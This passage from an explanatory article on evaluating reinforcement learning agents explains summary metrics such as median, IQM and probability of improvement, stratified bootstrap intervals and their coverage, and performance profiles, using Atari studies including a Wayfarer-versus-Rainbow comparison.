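| Profile at 0.2 | 83% | 100% |
| Profile at 1 | 58% | 50% |
| Profile at 10 | 0% | 8% |
| Probability of improvement | 0.58 | 0.42 |

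B has the higher mean because of game 6, and the smaller gap because A scored nothing on game 1. A leads on every summary that depends on the games in between. The profiles cross twice, so neither agent is ahead at every threshold. Agarwal and colleagues note that such crossings are normal for a benchmark with many games.

Changing a few scores shows what each summary does not reflect. If B's best run on game 6 had scored 1,500 instead of 15, B's mean would have jumped from 2.48 to about 126, while its median, IQM and optimality gap would have stayed the same. If A had scored zero in both runs on game 2, its median would still be 1.30, but its IQM would drop to 1.20. If A's score on game 1 rose from 0 to 0.6, which might be a breakthrough on a hard game, its median and IQM would not change, but its optimality gap would fall from 0.24 to 0.14.

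When scores are never negative, most of these numbers are areas or points on the profile. The mean is the whole area under the curve, and the optimality gap is the area above the curve up to the target. The count of games above the human reference is a point on a similar curve that uses game averages instead of runs. Agarwal and colleagues prefer to count runs because the share of runs above a threshold is an unbiased estimate, unlike the share of game averages.

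### The win count's closest relative

With one run per agent, the probability of improvement is the share of games won, counting each tie as half a win. With more runs, it is the average of the estimated win probabilities for each game. Multiplying this average by the number of games, $G$, gives the expected number of wins from one new run of each agent, which is 6 × 0.583 = 3.5 in the example.

Extra runs make this estimate more precise without changing what it estimates, which is an advantage over the win count. For the earlier agent with a 60% chance of winning on each of 57 games, the expected win count rises from 34 with one run to 51 with 24 runs, while the expected probability of improvement stays at 0.6. Like the win count, the probability of improvement needs no human reference and ignores the size of the wins.

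The other gain is an interval, computed by resampling the runs (a method described below). For the six games, the 95% interval is 0.38 to 0.75. It includes 0.5, so the data don't show which agent is more likely to win. Agarwal and colleagues call a result significant if the whole interval is above 0.5, and "statistically meaningful" if its upper end is also above 0.75. The 0.75 rule seems too lenient to measure much by itself, since having fewer runs widens the interval and makes the rule easier to pass.

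They applied the measure to published claims that new algorithms improved on older ones on Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels a program generates. Several of the improvements were only 50 to 70% likely on a given game, and UCB-DrAC had just a 40 to 50% chance of beating PLR, the algorithm it was supposed to improve on.

A's average can exceed one half even when B is the likelier winner on most games. If A were certain to win 10 of 57 games and had a 45.5% chance on each of the other 47, its probability of improvement would be 0.55, although B would be favored on those 47. Only separate per-game estimates can show this, and they need many more runs.

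### A hundred runs of five agents

Agarwal and colleagues tested how much these summaries vary in practice. They trained five agents (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on each of the 26 games of Atari 100k. Published comparisons of these agents had used 5 to 20 runs and usually reported the median. The team repeatedly drew small samples from their runs to see what a paper with 3, 5 or 10 runs might have reported. Including a variant of DrQ and another 100 runs of DER per game, the study took 18,200 runs and roughly 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time.

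The medians varied so much that published values could be well above or below what the same agent would score on average. For example, the published medians put OTR ahead of DER, but the larger study suggests that DER may be better. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it takes 50 to 100 runs per game to make a median's uncertainty small, more than the 20 or 30 that researchers often assume are enough.

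The median is also biased. Suppose an agent always scores 0.2 on one game and 0.5 on another, and scores 0 or 2 with equal probability on a third. The true means are 0.2, 0.5 and 1, so the true median is 0.5. With one run per game, the median is 0.2 half of the time and 0.5 the other half, so its average is 0.35. Averaging the medians from many such experiments would not remove this error.

The bias in the study was large enough to matter. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, while its lead over the DrQ variant was only about 0.08. The size and direction of the bias also depended on the agent, so it doesn't cancel when two agents have the same number of runs. The IQM was much less biased. Between 3 and 100 runs, SPR's expected median shifted by 0.05 and its expected IQM by 0.006.

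The researchers tested how large an improvement each summary can detect by comparing SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. With medians, they needed 25 runs per game to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement. They needed far fewer with the IQM. When they didn't raise the scores, the medians of two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%.

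An interval around a summary reflects luck in training, but it can't reveal that two agents were scored differently. One of the problems Agarwal and colleagues found was of this kind. The CURL paper had reported CURL's best result from ten evaluations during training, and compared it with DER's result at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL's published figure.

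They also trained DER twice with the same 100 random seeds and found little correlation between the two sets of scores, because GPUs don't repeat calculations exactly. So matching two agents' runs by seed, as some recent papers do, probably removes little of the noise.

### How the stratified bootstrap works

Since few researchers can afford 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend estimating the uncertainty from the runs that exist. Their method, the stratified bootstrap, has four steps:

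1. For each game, draw $N$ runs at random from the agent's $N$ runs on that game. Put each one back after drawing it, so some runs will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the summary, such as the IQM, from all the drawn runs.
3. Repeat both steps many times. The study used 50,000 repetitions for most summaries and 2,000 for the probability of improvement.
4. Discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the results. The rest span the 95% interval.

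"Stratified" means that runs are resampled separately within each game, so every game keeps its weight. In the six-game example, B's two runs on game 6 scored 5 and 15. A quarter of the resamples will contain the 5 twice, which lowers B's mean to about 1.65, and another quarter will contain the 15 twice, which raises it to about 3.32. With the other games also resampled, the interval runs from 1.6 to 3.4 for B's mean and from 1.5 to 1.95 for A's, so B's higher mean could easily be due to luck in one game.

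A bootstrap with few runs per game tends to produce intervals that are too narrow. The runs in a small sample lie closer to their own average than to the true average, so resampling them understates the variance of the mean by a factor of $(N-1)/N$ on average. If the mean over many games is close to normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval should contain the true value about 89% of the time with three runs, 92% with five and 94% with ten. With one run, every resample is identical and the interval has no width.

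Agarwal and colleagues tested the intervals for DER by treating the result of all 200 runs as the truth, drawing 10,000 smaller sets of runs and checking how often the interval contained the 200-run result. With 10 runs per game, the intervals for the median and the IQM contained it about as often as they should, but with 3 runs they were too narrow. Intervals for the mean score on one game were much worse. They needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games even 30 were not enough. Combining 26 games evens out errors that would make an interval for any one of them unreliable, so the method can support a claim about the whole set with too few runs to support a reliable claim about a single game such as Alien.

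Overlapping intervals also don't prove that two agents are equal, so researchers should calculate an interval for the difference instead. With five runs, the interval for the improvement in median score from DER to the DrQ variant was 0.01 to 0.21. On the full ALE, where most agents had five runs per game, the intervals for M-IQN and one version of Rainbow overlapped heavily, even though the M-IQN paper had reported a higher median for M-IQN.

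### The games stay the same

Every resample contains the same games, so the interval estimates what would happen if someone trained the agent again on those games. It does not cover games outside the set. With 1,000 runs per game, the interval would be very narrow, but six new games could still reverse the result.

Resampling the games as well as the runs extends the intervals' guarantee to new games. Agarwal and colleagues did this for 55 games and got much wider intervals than from resampling runs alone, because agents' scores differ greatly between easy and hard games. This method requires the tested games to be a random sample, as does a sign test about new games.

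A simulation from outside Atari shows how large the difference can be. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) studies agents that operate computer applications, with tasks that come in several scenarios and configurations. When the goal was to estimate performance across the wider range of such tasks, nominal 95% intervals computed by resampling only repeated attempts contained the true value 17% of the time. Resampling the configurations too raised this to 56%, and resampling the scenarios as well raised it to 95%. The figures would be different for Atari, but a reader makes the same error by applying a runs-only interval to games in general.

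*AdaStop* raises this as an objection to the whole approach. It plots three sets of IQM intervals for the same Atari results, and they look very different. The narrowest are easy to read, but the paper considers their theoretical meaning unclear because they don't account for the games' different score distributions. The two wider sets treat all the games as very different from one another, and one also corrects for comparing several agents, but both are too wide to support any conclusion.

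The stratified bootstrap resamples each game separately, so the point about different distributions is not quite right as a criticism of it. But someone does have to choose between the intervals, and that choice depends on the question being asked, not on the data.

As a compromise, *AdaStop* suggests grouping similar games, such as the maze games or the easy ones, and treating each group's scores as coming from one distribution. That would give narrower intervals than treating every game as unique, but it would require evidence that the games in a group are alike. Alien and Ms. Pac-Man might be similar enough, but the 2016 list of hard games puts Freeway, where agents now score close to the maximum, together with Montezuma's Revenge. If the groups are wrong, the intervals will be too narrow again, and the paper leaves this problem open.

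### Bounds that hold for any distribution

The bootstrap's 95% is an approximation that improves with more runs. Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, wanted a guarantee that holds for any number of runs above one and any distribution of scores. Their summary is a relative of the probability of improvement. For algorithm $i$, it is

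$$y_i = \sum_{j}\sum_{k} q_{j,k}\,P(X_{k,j} \le X_{i,j})$$

where $X_{i,j}$ is the score of a run of algorithm $i$ on task $j$, and $k$ ranges over all the algorithms in the comparison. Each term is the chance that a run of $i$ at least matches a run of $k$. The weights $q$ come from a game against an adversary, much as in Nash averaging, so that no algorithm benefits from a task that happens to appear in many versions.

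Their method starts with a range of possible score distributions for every algorithm on every task. From these it computes the possible win probabilities, then the possible weights, and finally the lowest and highest possible value of each $y_i$. They prove that, with at least the stated probability, all the intervals contain their true values simultaneously.

The guarantee requires many runs. The test used four algorithms and nine small tasks, with runs short enough to do millions of them. The table shows how often at least one interval missed its true value, which should happen at most 5% of the time. It also shows what share of the differences between algorithms each method detected. No method could be expected to detect more than 83% of them, because two of the algorithms were nearly equal.

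| Runs per algorithm and task | Guaranteed bounds: missed | Guaranteed bounds: detected | Bootstrap: missed | Bootstrap: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 11.2% | 11% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 8.4% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 5.7% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 33% | 6.9% | 83% |

The guaranteed bounds never failed, but they detected no differences until 10,000 runs. The bootstrap was far more useful but failed somewhat too often. As a compromise, Jordan and colleagues recommend intervals based on the t-distribution and 1,000 to 10,000 runs. For two agents on 57 Atari games, even 1,000 runs would take more than 600 GPU years at the speeds Nagarajan and colleagues reported.

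*Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) is also pessimistic about the bootstrap. It treated the results of about 334,000 runs of each of eight algorithms on each of 14 simple tasks as the truth, and concluded that researchers shouldn't rely on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 runs per task, whereas Agarwal and colleagues had found 10 to be enough.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies ran different tests. Agarwal and colleagues checked one agent's interval at a time, against fixed human references. The 2024 study required the intervals of all eight algorithms to be right at once, and used the algorithms' own uncertain scores as references. To allow for the many comparisons, it divided the 5% error rate by 112, so each interval depended on very rare outcomes that a small sample of runs hardly ever contains. A paper that reports a single difference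 between two agents is closer to the first, easier case, while one that ranks eight agents is closer to the second.

The 2024 study also uses the mean rather than the IQM, because the IQM discards the worst results, and someone who wants an algorithm to work reliably on every problem needs a summary that includes them.

### A profile that could not separate DQN from Blob-PROST

A performance profile can also use significance tests. Recht (2018), in *Benchmarking Machine Learning with Performance Profiles*, took the means and standard deviations that Machado and colleagues had published for DQN and Blob-PROST, the agent with hand-designed features. On each game, the agent with the higher mean got a distance of zero. The other agent's distance was the negative logarithm of the p-value from Welch's t-test, so stronger evidence of a difference gave a larger distance. For every $\tau$, the profile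 showed the share of games on which an agent's distance was at most $\tau$.

When each agent had trained for 200 million frames, the two curves nearly overlapped and crossed repeatedly. Recht called the agents "essentially indistinguishable" and argued that Machado and colleagues had conceded too much by describing DQN and its relatives as the best methods overall. As a check, the same plot clearly separated Blob-PROST after 200 million frames from DQN after 10 million.

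With two agents, this profile amounts to a win count. Each curve starts at the agent's share of games won. As $\tau$ grows, the significance level gets stricter and the curve also includes the losses that aren't significant at that level, so the distance between the curves is the difference between the agents' numbers of significant wins. If the curves match, the agents have about the same number of significant wins at every level. They can still play differently, because a significant win for Blob-PROST on any other game would balance DQN's huge lead on Star Gunner.

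Recht admits that the t-test assumes normally distributed scores, which is clearly wrong here, and would have preferred a rank-based test if the individual runs had been available. Agarwal and colleagues add that the method ignores the size of the gaps, and with only five runs of DQN it would also have missed some real differences. The analysis undermines a claim that DQN beats Blob-PROST on most games, but an agent could match another on this profile and still have a much higher mean or IQM.

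### When the summaries contradict each other

More runs don't always settle which agent is better, because two summaries can disagree even when both are precise. This happens in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (Ma, Nabati and colleagues, 2026), whose comparison agents include IMPALA, an established algorithm, and IMPALA-Macro, a version that chooses four actions at a time. The table gives their human-normalised scores over 56 Atari games, with 95% stratified bootstrap intervals.

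| | IMPALA | IMPALA-Macro |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.55 (16.07 to 17.07) | 18.01 (17.88 to 18.15) |
| Median | 2.33 (2.30 to 2.37) | 2.36 (2.22 to 2.45) |
| IQM | 3.17 (3.08 to 3.23) | 2.69 (2.66 to 2.71) |

IMPALA-Macro has the higher mean, IMPALA has the higher IQM, and we can't separate them by the median. Their intervals don't overlap for either the mean or the IQM. These intervals are probably too narrow, because there are only three runs per game, but widening them by about a fifth, as the earlier calculation suggests, would still leave gaps.

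The best runs explain this. The IQM uses only the middle half of the scores, which supplies about 10% of IMPALA's mean and 7% of IMPALA-Macro's. Nearly all the rest comes from the top quarter, where scores average roughly 60 for IMPALA and 67 for IMPALA-Macro. Choosing four actions at a time apparently helped on games where the agent was already dozens of times better than the human, and hurt on more ordinary ones. The IQM is the better summary for someone who doesn't value an increase from 60 to 67.

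Agarwal and colleagues found similar reversals among older agents. IQN had more runs than Rainbow above twice the human reference score, but fewer above lower thresholds. IQN therefore ranks above Rainbow when a summary gives more weight to very high scores, and below it when the summary penalises failures.

### Wayfarer and Rainbow on ten hard games

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) introduces Wayfarer, an agent that discovers useful sequences of behaviour for itself and can then choose one as if it were a single action. Lintunen and Machado tested it on ten games known for slow progress, with five runs per game. They report the median, IQM, mean and optimality gap with 95% bootstrap intervals, plot every run, and include three tables of scores for each game. Wayfarer outperforms Rainbow on all four summaries.

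A win count would have given the opposite result. The table compares the two agents using the paper's mean score for each game.

| | Rainbow | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 7 | 3 |
| Median | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Rainbow won five of its seven games (Freeway, Pitfall!, Pong, Solaris and Surround) by less than 0.15 in normalised score. On Pitfall!, it won by scoring 0 to Wayfarer's −3.1. Wayfarer's three wins are on Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, where it reached 88%, 49% and 136% of the human reference and Rainbow scored next to nothing. For anyone interested in games that are hard to explore, the summaries are more informative than the count.

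They also don't show that Rainbow's other two wins were large, by 0.72 on Beam Rider and by 1.17 on Skiing, where Wayfarer did much worse than random play. These two losses make Wayfarer's lead in the mean much smaller than its lead in the median.

Lintunen and Machado also check whether their results depend on when they measure the scores. They normally use the last 10% of training, but when they used the average over all of training instead, IQN and Rainbow swapped places in the ranking. They disclose that Rainbow and IQN trained under somewhat different rules, without sticky actions and with information about lost lives, which may have helped those two agents. The bootstrap intervals don't account for that difference, and they don't extend to the other 47 games, since these ten were chosen for being difficult.
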